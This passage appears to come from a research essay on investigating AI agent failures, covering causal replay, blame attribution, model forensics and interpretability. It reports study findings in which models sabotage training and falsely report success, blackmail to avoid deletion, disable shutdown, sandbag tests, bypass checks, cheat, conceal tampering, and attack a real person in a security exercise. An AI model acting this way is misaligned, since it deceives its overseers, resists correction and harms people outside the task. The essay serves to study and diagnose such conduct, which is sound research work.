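Replay methods change a step in a failed run and test whether the outcome changes. AgenTracer (2025) replaces one action with a correct one, reruns the rest, and uses the results to train a model that diagnoses failures. This only works if the correct action is known. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) avoids the problem by having the same model choose again. Its software keeps everything before step $k$ unchanged, has the model redo step $k$, continues the run to its end, and repeats this many times. If only 10 per cent of the reruns fail, a new choice at step $k$ would usually have prevented the failure.

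Redrawing one step also redraws every later step, so a change in the outcome may come from a later step. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. Redrawing the lookup prevents most of the refunds, but only because the agent then makes its decision again. Shah therefore identifies the latest step at which redrawing still has a statistically detectable effect, called the "point of commitment". In this run, that would be the decision, if the refund call nearly always follows it.

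The rule has a weakness, because the effects an investigator can detect depend on the number of reruns. Suppose redrawing the tool call prevents the refund 3 per cent of the time. An investigator would usually miss this effect with twenty reruns but detect it with a thousand, and the point of commitment would then move from the decision to the tool call. Investigators should report the effect at every step, or decide beforehand how large an effect must be to count.

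A bigger limitation is that redrawing shows when a run became bound to fail, but not why the system was prone to fail. If the agent approves this refund every time it sees the outdated returns page, redrawing never helps and no step appears to have any effect, even though the page is an obvious cause. To find that cause, the investigator has to change something other than the random draw. Shah's software can also replace a tool's result, edit the history, force an action or switch to another model. The method found the right step in small artificial examples with known causes, but Shah did not test it on real failures.

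### Faults in what the agent retrieved

Retrieval faults are hard to trace because an agent reacts to what it finds. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) gave agents questions that needed two or three searches in a row. They corrupted the result of one search and let the agent continue. For the runs that ended in a wrong answer, they tested whether four methods, all with access to the correct answer, could identify the corrupted search.

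One method attributed each failure to the earliest search whose documents lacked the words of the correct answer. Pothuru and colleagues tested it with obvious corruption, such as a search that returned no documents. It was right 91 per cent of the time when the fault was in the first search, but never when the fault was in the second or third. It named the first search in 96 per cent of all failures, wherever the fault was.

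In a harder test, they changed a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. In the 51 failures with a fault in the second search, a language model judge correctly identified the faulty search 49 per cent of the time. Redoing one search cleanly while keeping the others fixed was right 59 per cent of the time, though the difference could be due to chance. Redoing one search and letting the agent continue was right only 14 per cent of the time, probably because of the problem Shah describes. When the agent continues after the first search is redone, a clean search also replaces the corrupted second one, so the run succeeds and the method wrongly identifies the first search as the fault.

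To test whether the outdated returns page caused the failure, an investigator should therefore replace only that page and keep everything else the agent retrieved. Without a record of what the agent retrieved, people may look for the fault in the wrong place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which corrupted shared memory was mistaken for misalignment in the model.

A replay method can also find only the causes it can change. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) simulated agents that handle payments and planted causes in 545 cases. In 365 of them, the cause was a fault in the surrounding systems, such as a lost message confirming a payment. A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed all of these losses, about $114,000, to the agent. Correcting the actions it identified recovered none of the money. Sharma's agents were fixed procedures, not language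 models, and the method was a simplified stand-in for Causal Agent Replay. But the misattribution follows logically from what the method could change, so it would occur with any agent. If the investigator of the refund never varies the tool, replay cannot identify the tool's missing check as a cause.

### Audita: duties, replays and abstention

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of causation to groups of agents. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier ones it acted on, so later tampering can be detected. After an accident, the software discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and looks for the smallest sets of messages that satisfy the definition. A required message that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, can also count as a cause. The software scores each cause by Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility.

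Audita then reruns the case without the suspected cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the accident falls by a margin set beforehand. Otherwise it abstains, so its typical error is to miss a cause. If the system's calculations vary between identical runs, the software has to repeat the rerun and report a confidence interval.

Du and Chen first tested this on agents solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined their answers and a verifier checked the result. The researchers planted faults and measured how far each method's degrees of responsibility were from the true ones.

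| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| Language model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were joint causes, because the aggregator had a written duty that, if performed, would have prevented the failure. A benchmark that records only one cause per failure would have left out the aggregator in nearly all of them.

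The comparison gives Audita an advantage, because Du and Chen calculated the true degrees from the same definition and the same duties that the software uses. For the same reason, its perfect score on their simulated robot accidents mainly confirms that the software does what they intended. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. An accident investigator who does not assign blame should therefore use only the causal part of the output.

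The test on accidents with no culprit is more informative. Audita identified no culprit in any of the 300 cases, while language model judges identified one in every run, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Always finding a culprit is a serious defect in a tool for accident investigation, because investigators also need to rule out causes.

### Dividing an interaction

Suppose that an investigator reruns the refund agent with the customer's order record either clear or ambiguous, and with the system prompt either clear or ambiguous. (These rates are invented and replace the earlier ones.)

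| | Clear prompt | Ambiguous prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clear record | 0.1% | 1% |
| Ambiguous record | 1% | 20% |

The two ambiguities together raise the failure rate by 19.9 points over the cleanest version. Clarifying either the record or the prompt alone lowers the rate from 20 to 1 per cent, a reduction of 19 points. The two reductions add up to 38 points, nearly twice the original rise, because most of the failures occur only when both ambiguities are present, so either clarification prevents them. By Tian and Pearl's lower bound, each ambiguity was necessary for at least 95 per cent of the failures.

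Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group, produce shares that add up correctly. The method introduces the factors one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages over every possible order. If the record becomes ambiguous first, it adds 0.9 points, and if it becomes ambiguous after the prompt, it adds 19. Its share is

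$$\phi_{\text{record}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0.1)+(20-1)\big] = 9.95 \text{ points}$$

The prompt gets 9.95 points as well, and the two shares sum to 19.9.

Each factor alone adds 0.9 points to the failure rate, and the other 18.1 points appear only when both are present. Shapley's method splits those 18.1 points equally because it assumes that factors with interchangeable effects deserve equal shares. That assumption is reasonable for dividing money, but the reruns don't show that each factor caused half of the rise, and an investigator could defend other assumptions. If the records had been ambiguous for years and somebody changed the prompt last week, it would be natural to say that the change raised the failure rate by 19 points.

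The shares also depend on which factors the investigator includes. Suppose the investigator adds the refund tool's missing check as a third factor, and that no unauthorised refund goes out when the check is in place. Averaging over all six orders of the three factors gives the missing check about 7.0 of the 20 points, and the record and the prompt about 6.5 each. The record's share has fallen by a third, although the record and its effect are unchanged. The missing check gets only about 7 points even though adding the check would prevent all 20.

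So a Shapley value is a poor guide to what to repair. If 10,000 such requests arrive each month, the retailer makes about 2,000 wrongful refunds. Clarifying the prompt cuts that to 100, and then clarifying the records cuts it to 10. Rewriting a sentence in the prompt might take an hour, while correcting thousands of records might take months. That difference in effort is a reason to start with the prompt, and the equal shares don't reflect it. Recommending the prompt change first and listing the ambiguous records as a contributing factor would be more useful than assigning half the failure to each. The records might come first if, for example, several other agents rely on them.

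Sharma compared dividing a loss among its causes with repairing them. In one simulated case, a merchant lost $28 because of two faulty messages, and repairing either would have prevented the loss. Shapley values assigned $14 to each message. Across the infrastructure failures, searching for the smallest set of repairs that removed the loss recovered all the money and took an average of 2.3 reruns per case, compared with 280 for calculating the Shapley values. Language model agents would need many more reruns for either method because their results vary, so the practical case for the simpler search is probably at least as strong for them.

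The customer's claim that a promise was made could be another factor in the same experiment. An investigator can remove the claim from the conversation and measure the effect. Since the retailer cannot control what customers claim, a large effect would be a reason to change how the agent handles unverified claims.

### When no step is decisive

All these methods involve searching for something specific to change. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe three reasons the search can fail: the records may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to find in them, or there may be no decisive step. They call the last case diffuse causation, in which harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and they think such harm can only be attributed to the participating agents together.

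Their report also describes a case that comes close. In 2025 four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then took the file as evidence that the list was real, and the group spent four days searching for it although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Under the earliest-error rule, the cause would be o3's invention of the list. That explains why the search began, but its length had more to do with shared files that carried no record of their origin. Audita might also miss this cause, because it assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages.

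The share of failures with a decisive step varies widely. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied simulated customer service agents that change airline or shop records. They looked for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal, and found one in 66 of 596 failures (11 per cent). The share was 2 per cent for the shop and 36 per cent for the airline. In a separate test of a different model on a telephone company's tasks, it was 87 per cent.

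In most of the other failures, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach, which is not a diffuse failure in Reid and colleagues' sense. By convention, the decisive step in such a run is the point where the agent gave up, usually the last step. On the shop tasks, always naming the last step therefore matched the label 96 per cent of the time, without any diagnosis. "The agent stopped before finishing" describes such a failure well, and adding a step number gives an engineer almost no more information.

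When causation is diffuse, an investigator can't name one decisive step but can still reach a finding about the system, as Leveson did about the Moerdijk explosion. With agents, the investigator can also test the finding. For example, they could run the group many times, with and without labels showing who created each shared file and from what evidence, and compare how often a false belief spreads. If it spread much less often with the labels, their absence would be a well-supported contributing factor.

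### There is no neutral model

An investigator can measure what an ambiguous prompt contributed by comparing it with a clear one, but there is no equally obvious alternative to compare the model with. Removing the weights leaves nothing to run. Random weights would produce gibberish and never call the refund tool, so the failure rate would be zero, and the comparison would attribute every failure and every correct refund to the model.

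The investigator can substitute another working model, but the current model's measured contribution to the failure then depends on which substitute is used. Suppose the refund agent fails 20 per cent of the time with its current model, 2 per cent with a competitor's and 35 per cent with the version the retailer used last year. The current model's failure rate is 18 points higher than the competitor's but 15 points lower than last year's version. Sharma had the same difficulty when measuring how much of a loss came from the agent's decisions. Sharma used the best available procedure for handling payments as the reference, and acknowledges that with a stronger one, more of the loss would have been attributed to the agents.

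Even a fair substitute for the model changes many things at once. When Naagarajan and Streif changed only the model on the same airline tasks, the share of failures with a decisive step ranged from 35 per cent to zero. The models differed in how they failed as well as how often. The retailer's engineers may also have adjusted the prompt over months to suit the current model, in which case another model might do badly with it for reasons unrelated to the refund.

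The choice of comparison should depend on the decision to be made. If the retailer upgraded its model last week, the previous version is the right comparison, because the retailer can go back to it. If the retailer is choosing a supplier, the comparison should include the models it could buy, each with a prompt adjusted to suit it. A developer deciding what to retrain needs to test something narrower than the weights as a whole, such as the model's tendency to treat unverified promises as permission. The finding should name the comparison so that another investigator can check it, as in "the failure rate was 18 points higher than with the competitor's model under the same prompt" rather than "the model contributed 18 points".

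## Experiments that ask whether a harmful act was a mistake or deliberate

An agent that wrongly refunds the coffee machine may have done so by mistake or deliberately, and the two cases need different fixes. If the agent mistakes the outdated returns page for the retailer's current policy, deleting the page would fix the problem. If it knows that a human has to approve the refund but issues it anyway to satisfy the customer, it would probably find another excuse after the page was deleted. The retailer would then need a check in the refund tool that the agent cannot bypass, and perhaps a different model.

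*If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives a more serious example, in which a model deletes code that monitors its actions. If the model was only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that blocks deletions until a person approves them should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would work around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection.

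### Mistake and misalignment

The essay calls the investigation of such cases model forensics. It defines a harmful act as misalignment if the system knowingly went against the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm. These definitions apply however large or small the harm is, so an agent that wipes a company's database because it is confused has still made a mistake, and knowingly ignoring even a trivial instruction counts as misalignment.

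The essay lists ten alarming cases in which further investigation found a benign explanation. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, but stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. The list is a good reason not to infer intent from an act alone. It doesn't show how often benign explanations are correct, because its purpose was to collect such cases.

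*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is much harder to explain as confusion. The researchers placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to train a model in a way Gemini had objected to. In its reasoning, Gemini noted that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably restart it. It instead planted a file that made the disputed part of the training do nothing, then reported that the training had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions. Gemini secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of the simulation.

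Concealment is good evidence that a system knew an act was wrong, because otherwise it would have little reason to hide it. But the researchers had searched for scenarios that produce such failures, and in 12 of the 20 runs Gemini wrote that the situation might be a test. It didn't write this in the run described here, though it may still have suspected a test.

### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

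*Model Incrimination*, a paper in the same line of research, describes a two-step procedure. The investigator reads the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the model acted, then edits the prompt or environment to test what each hypothesis predicts. The chain of thought may not reflect what drove the model, but in the first step it only has to suggest hypotheses worth testing. Because nobody knows the true motive, the investigator looks for agreement between experiments with different weaknesses.

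The essay applies the procedure to Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi had to add an automatic check for type errors (places where a program uses the wrong kind of data) to a software library, and then commit a small file (save it to the project's history). The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi broke its instructions and forced the commit through without fixing the errors.

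Kimi's reasoning often mentioned how much work the repairs would take, which suggested laziness. If that was the motive, Kimi should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the researchers reduced the number of errors. The main rival explanation was that Kimi thought it was not supposed to fix the errors. In that case, it should sometimes have advised against fixing them when the researchers described the situation in the third person, but it never did. Together, these results are reasonably strong evidence that Kimi chose the shortcut to save effort.

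They don't show that Kimi knew the user would object. To test that, the researchers let Kimi choose how broad a review of its work should be, where a narrow review would miss the shortcut. A model trying to hide a shortcut should choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work, but Kimi did not. The essay concludes that the laziness was real and found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warns that this could easily be wrong. Kimi might have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been unwilling to cover up what it had done.

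How much this negative result should count depends on how likely the test was to expose a model that did know. Call that probability $c$, and assume that a model that didn't know would never appear to cover anything up. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{knew}\mid\text{no cover-up})}{P(\text{did not know}\mid\text{no cover-up})}=\frac{P(\text{knew})}{P(\text{did not know})}\times(1-c)$$

An investigator who starts at even odds and thinks $c$ is 90 per cent ends with a 9 per cent probability that Kimi knew. If $c$ is only 20 per cent, the probability is still 44 per cent. Investigators can estimate $c$ by running the same test on a model secretly instructed to cheat and hide the cheating, and counting how often it chooses the narrow review.

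### Removing a line from the prompt

The essay also reports an experiment by Hopman and colleagues on models that blackmail people who threaten to delete them, behaviour that looks like self-preservation. The prompt included an instruction to analyse the model's situation and how it affected the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed this instruction, the blackmail rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 per cent.

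Tian and Pearl's lower bound implies that the instruction was necessary for at least 79 per cent of the blackmail. That would justify naming it as a cause, but is much weaker evidence about the motive. The instruction might have led Claude to act out a drama it thought the user wanted, or it might have drawn attention to a threat that Claude was already disposed to resist. The blackmail rate would fall without the instruction in either case. The 18 per cent rate that remains without it also needs an explanation.

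*AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misaligned behaviour in agents, shows a similar pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62.1 per cent of runs when it faced a threat and had an opportunity to act on it, and in about 35 per cent when the researchers removed either the threat or the opportunity.

An edit can also fail to reveal a real cause when another cause is enough to produce the behaviour, as with the two outdated returns pages. In *Why Did My Model Do That?* (2026), Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar whose main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority. Kimi disclosed the monitoring to the investors in 65 per cent of runs. Changing the company's location to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But after the researchers removed several stronger reasons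 to disclose, the same change lowered the rate from 19 to 3 per cent.

### Resampling a step of reasoning

Singh and colleagues also had DeepSeek R1 take an easy maths test and report anything suspicious about it. During the test, R1 found a note apparently written by an earlier instance of itself. According to the note, the earlier instance had swapped hard questions for easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. R1 then reported nothing suspicious in 46.9 per cent of runs. When the stated reason was fun instead, R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs, so it evidently understood that the instruction to report anything suspicious covered the note.

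R1's reasoning often argued that it was the same model as the note's author and should act consistently with it. To test whether such a sentence matters, an investigator can cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model finish many times, then do the same from just after it. The sentence's score is the difference between the two rates:

$$\text{score}(s)=P(\text{deceives}\mid\text{reasoning through } s)-P(\text{deceives}\mid\text{reasoning before } s)$$

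Singh and colleagues did this with 50 continuations from each point. In one deceptive run, a sentence noting that the previous instance had already done the tampering scored +0.207, the highest in the run. This is weak evidence by itself, because the margin of error with 50 continuations on each side can be as large as 0.2, and the highest score in a long text is more likely to be high by chance. They tested only two runs this way, which they acknowledge limits the result.

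The method also misses ideas that recur. If the model drops a sentence but makes the same point two lines later, the score will be near zero even though the idea matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly to measure a sentence's resilience, how strongly its content tends to return. Singh and colleagues used repeated resampling to keep sentences about the previous instance out of R1's reasoning as R1 wrote it, and the deception rate fell from 46.9 to 33.0 per cent.

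Changing the note's author from a previous instance of the model to a whistleblowing employee had a much larger effect, lowering R1's deception rate to 7.4 per cent. The same change at most halved the rates of other models. If neither change altered anything else, the sentences were necessary for at least 30 per cent of R1's deceptions and the note's authorship for at least 84 per cent. The authorship may have influenced R1 even when R1 wrote nothing about it, or changing the author may also have changed how persuasive the note was. Removing the note's closing appeal for understanding also reduced the deception considerably. R1 doubted the note about equally often whoever had written it, so the effect probably isn't due to R1 trusting its own notes more.

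Resampling can also provide evidence against a suspected motive. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often models resorted to blackmail. An investigator who quoted such a sentence as proof of motive would be citing something that had almost no effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone.

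### Did o3 misunderstand the instructions?

In 2024 the research organisation Apollo Research published *Frontier Models Are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, which included a test for deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. Before taking an arithmetic test, the model reads a document saying that if it scores above 50 per cent, the developers will make it unlearn what it knows and will not deploy it. Apollo presented deliberate failure on this test as scheming. Singh and colleagues argue that models may instead have misread the document as an instruction to score badly.

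They rewrote the materials to make clear that the developers did not want a low score. One version marked the section on consequences as a note for developers only. Another moved it to a list of changes, where they explained that the section still applied but that the model was not supposed to see it. When they combined the edits, R1's sandbagging fell from 60.5 to 4.2 per cent, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6 per cent to zero. The threat still applied, so a model that underperformed purely to protect itself would be expected to keep underperforming.

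Singh and colleagues write at one point that ambiguous instructions fully explain the sandbagging in both models, but elsewhere they are less confident about o3. Their caution about o3 is justified. R1's full chain of thought contains repeated questions about whether it is supposed to avoid doing too well, which is evidence that R1 misunderstood the instructions, but the researchers could not read o3's full reasoning. The fall to zero shows that the ambiguous wording was necessary for o3's sandbagging in this test, but not that o3 misunderstood it. A model trying to avoid unlearning might underperform only when the wording gave it an excuse.

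To separate these explanations, researchers could keep the confusing wording but replace unlearning with something harmless, such as a change to the model's version number. If o3 still underperformed as often, misunderstanding would be the better explanation. If it stopped underperforming, the cause must have included the threat of unlearning as well as the ambiguous instructions.

### When a model argues itself into it

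In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had no part in the exercise. It had described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas". If it sincerely believed that, the attack would count as a mistake.

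*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5's attack. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers recreated the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and uninvolved, and let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools. They also questioned it directly. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would hurt a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

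These answers came from separate runs in which somebody had asked the question, so the attack may not have been knowing defiance, even though it looks like it. The answers show that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm from the information it had, but not that it did so while attacking. Lynch and colleagues face the same problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which helped a fictional company founder hide a payment from investors in one run, but identified the misleading figure and refused in another. The refusal shows that GPT-5.5 was able to recognise the problem, but it may still have failed to notice it in the run where it helped.

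The wording of the question also affects the result. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of seven models often continued the attack in situations where they answered that it would harm a real person. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answer and behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it read the evidence in a way that favoured the conclusion that would let it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a fictional maintainer, although many human programmers keep such files. The fact that all the errors supported the same view is weaker evidence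 of motivated reasoning than it seems, because the maintainer was real and anyone arguing otherwise would need bad arguments. Stronger evidence is that Mythos 5 made more of these errors than less capable models from the same company, and that it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on, without evidence to support the change.

Motivated reasoning falls between the two definitions. The model may not have registered that it was doing wrong, but giving it the facts, which should stop an ordinary mistake, did not reliably stop it. A monitor that reads the chain of thought may also miss the problem, because the reasoning presents the act as legitimate. The researchers suspect that training rewarded conclusions that allowed tasks to continue, but they had no access to Anthropic's training data. The failure of the 16 corrections is better established than its explanation,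 and it is enough for an accident finding to recommend that operators block access to outside systems instead of relying on clearer instructions.

### Self-reports and motives

Asking the model why it acted is easy but unreliable. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its changes to the funding email, it cited protecting investors in all the runs where it disclosed the surveillance, legal compliance in 97 per cent of them and ethics in 84 per cent. But removing the ethical problem reduced disclosure from 65 to 35 per cent, while stating that investors faced no risk reduced it only to 54 per cent. This suggests that the ethical problem influenced disclosure more than the risk to investors did. When Kimi had to rank its motives, it put human rights first, which fits these results better.

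The form of the question also changed a model's judgement of its own cheating. Singh and colleagues had Kimi K2 Thinking guess a secret number using unreliable hints, and in 76.8 per cent of runs it cheated by opening the file that contained the answer. The model answered yes about 80 per cent of the time when asked afterwards whether this was legitimate, but never when asked about the same behaviour in the third person. An investigator who asked only one of these questions could confidently report a mistake or a knowing violation, depending on which one they chose.

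Some harmful acts come with little reasoning to examine. In *AM-Bench*, Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6 per cent of responses but displayed full strategic reasoning in only 30 per cent of all responses, so at least 45 per cent of its misaligned responses lacked it. If future models write down less of their reasoning, investigators will lose their main source of hypotheses. A monitor that could answer any yes-or-no question about a model would not replace that source, because somebody would still have to think of the right question. Measurements of a model's internal activity might help investigators find it.

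Even a model's complete reasoning may be consistent with several motives. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as acting on what a model believes its grader will reward, whether the model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. The two motives could produce identical behaviour during testing but very different behaviour once approval no longer served the other goal.

There may also be no single motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that one part of a network may drive an act while another represents disapproval of it, in which case whether "the model" knew has no clear answer. The essay therefore treats a motive as a simple description that helps predict behaviour across many situations. On that view, an investigator can report that Kimi takes more shortcuts as the workload grows, and an engineer can check this on other tasks, without either deciding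 whether a model can really be lazy.

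## Evidence from inside the model and from its training data

The experiments described so far change a system's inputs and record its outputs. An investigator who has the model's weights can also examine the calculations in between, and one who has the developer's training records can investigate where a tendency came from. For the coffee machine refund, the calculations might show whether the approval depended on the 90 days in the outdated page, regardless of the reasons the agent wrote down. The training records might show why the agent accepts unverified promises. Both kinds of evidence can lead to explanations that sound plausible but are hard to check, so a finding should depend on how well those explanations have been tested.

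### Overwriting part of a calculation

A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer takes a long list of numbers, called activations, and adds its results to them. Interpretability is the study of these internal calculations. Its most direct experiment, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another.

Suppose an investigator prepares two versions of the refund conversation that differ only in whether the old page gives 90 or 30 days. At the point of decision, the agent approves the refund with a probability of 60 per cent in the 90-day version and 10 per cent in the 30-day version. (These figures are invented.) The investigator reruns the 90-day version but, at layer 20, overwrites the activations for the word "90" with those from the other run. If the probability of approval falls to 15 per cent, that one place accounts for most of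 the gap:

$$\frac{0.60-0.15}{0.60-0.10}=0.9$$

The investigator should also patch in the other direction. Copying the activations for "90" into the 30-day run might raise approval only to 25 per cent, closing 30 per cent of the gap. In that case, the agent would depend on those activations and on something else, perhaps information that earlier layers had already copied to later words.

Like the but-for test, patching can miss a cause that has a backup. In some models, when researchers disable one component, a later one takes over its function, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers. A simple patch then shows no effect from a component that produced the answer. Halpern's definition suggests holding the backup at its activations from the original run while patching the first component.

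Feature steering changes a concept instead of a place. A feature is a direction in the activations that seems to correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. They then add a multiple $\alpha$ of the feature's direction $d$ to the model's activations $h$:

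$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

In 2024 Anthropic steered Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude began bringing up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but not that it did so in a particular case. Similarly, stopping an engine by pouring water into the fuel tank doesn't prove that water stopped it last week.

An attribution graph maps a whole calculation. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with more readable units, called features, and compute how much each active feature contributed directly to each later one, roughly its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". Since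 the replacement only approximates the real model, the graph is a hypothesis. The researchers tested it by swapping the Texas features for California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a low rate for an accident investigator, who can't choose which prompt to explain.

### A persona behind broad misbehaviour

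In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the model. They reproduced the effect by training on wrong advice in several subjects. For example, when a user needed money quickly, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice told them to rob a bank.

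The researchers measured the activity of 2.1 million features on 44 test questions, before and after the bad training. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest of these responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

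Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned this character during pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses general text. Such a character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice in one subject strengthened the character, which then affected the model's answers in every subject. This evidence is about as strong as internal evidence currently gets, because they steered in both directions and across many models.

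A second team has since repeated much of this work. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature, which responds to attempts to turn the assistant "evil", produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent from bad training. Three of the four features that produced misalignment in Meta's Llama model had also appeared in an earlier study by Arditi and Chen. This overlap is encouraging, but the two studies were not fully independent because both used the autoencoder that Arditi and Chen had trained.

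The same experiments give a rough error rate for identifying causes from feature descriptions. Vetter and colleagues chose 126 features that had changed during the bad training and whose descriptions sounded relevant, but only 25 of them caused misalignment when steered. Features picked at random from those that had changed almost never did, so the descriptions are informative. Still, an investigator who named a feature as a cause based on its description alone would have been wrong about four times in five. How much a feature's activity had risen didn't predict whether steering it would cause misalignment.

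Vetter and colleagues found that, in two of the four models, subtracting the features that most strongly produced misalignment did not consistently restore good behaviour in the badly trained versions. Those features could cause the bad behaviour, but apparently either they weren't causing it in those versions or other features were enough to sustain it without them. An investigator therefore needs to test whether subtracting a feature restores good behaviour before naming it as a cause.

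A feature can be unusually active in a model that doesn't misbehave. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into good ones, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active once 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on their misalignment test. Misbehaviour appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. This makes the feature a useful early warning, but an investigator could also find it unusually active in a model that would never have caused the accident.

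### Features, neurons and sentences

A sparse autoencoder is itself learned, so two examiners who each train one on the same model can end up with different dictionaries. A concept missing from a dictionary won't appear in the results. Examiners could instead study the model's own neurons, the individual units inside its layers, which are the same for every examiner. Researchers had largely given this up because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

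In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata attributes the early mixed neurons mainly to fixable design problems and weak tools, and offers this as a working hypothesis. Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and behave predictably. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a calculation through neurons takes no more units than tracing it through autoencoder features.

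In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, examine what a neuron adds to the calculation as well as what makes it fire. They describe a neuron in Llama that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John". An automated description of what makes the neuron fire had left this out. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

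*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Even if each neuron is readable, an explanation may involve too many neurons to be readable itself. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep on each token for their predictions to stay almost the same. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.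 If the same is true of a decision about a refund, no single neuron will pass the but-for test, and an investigator will have to report a group.

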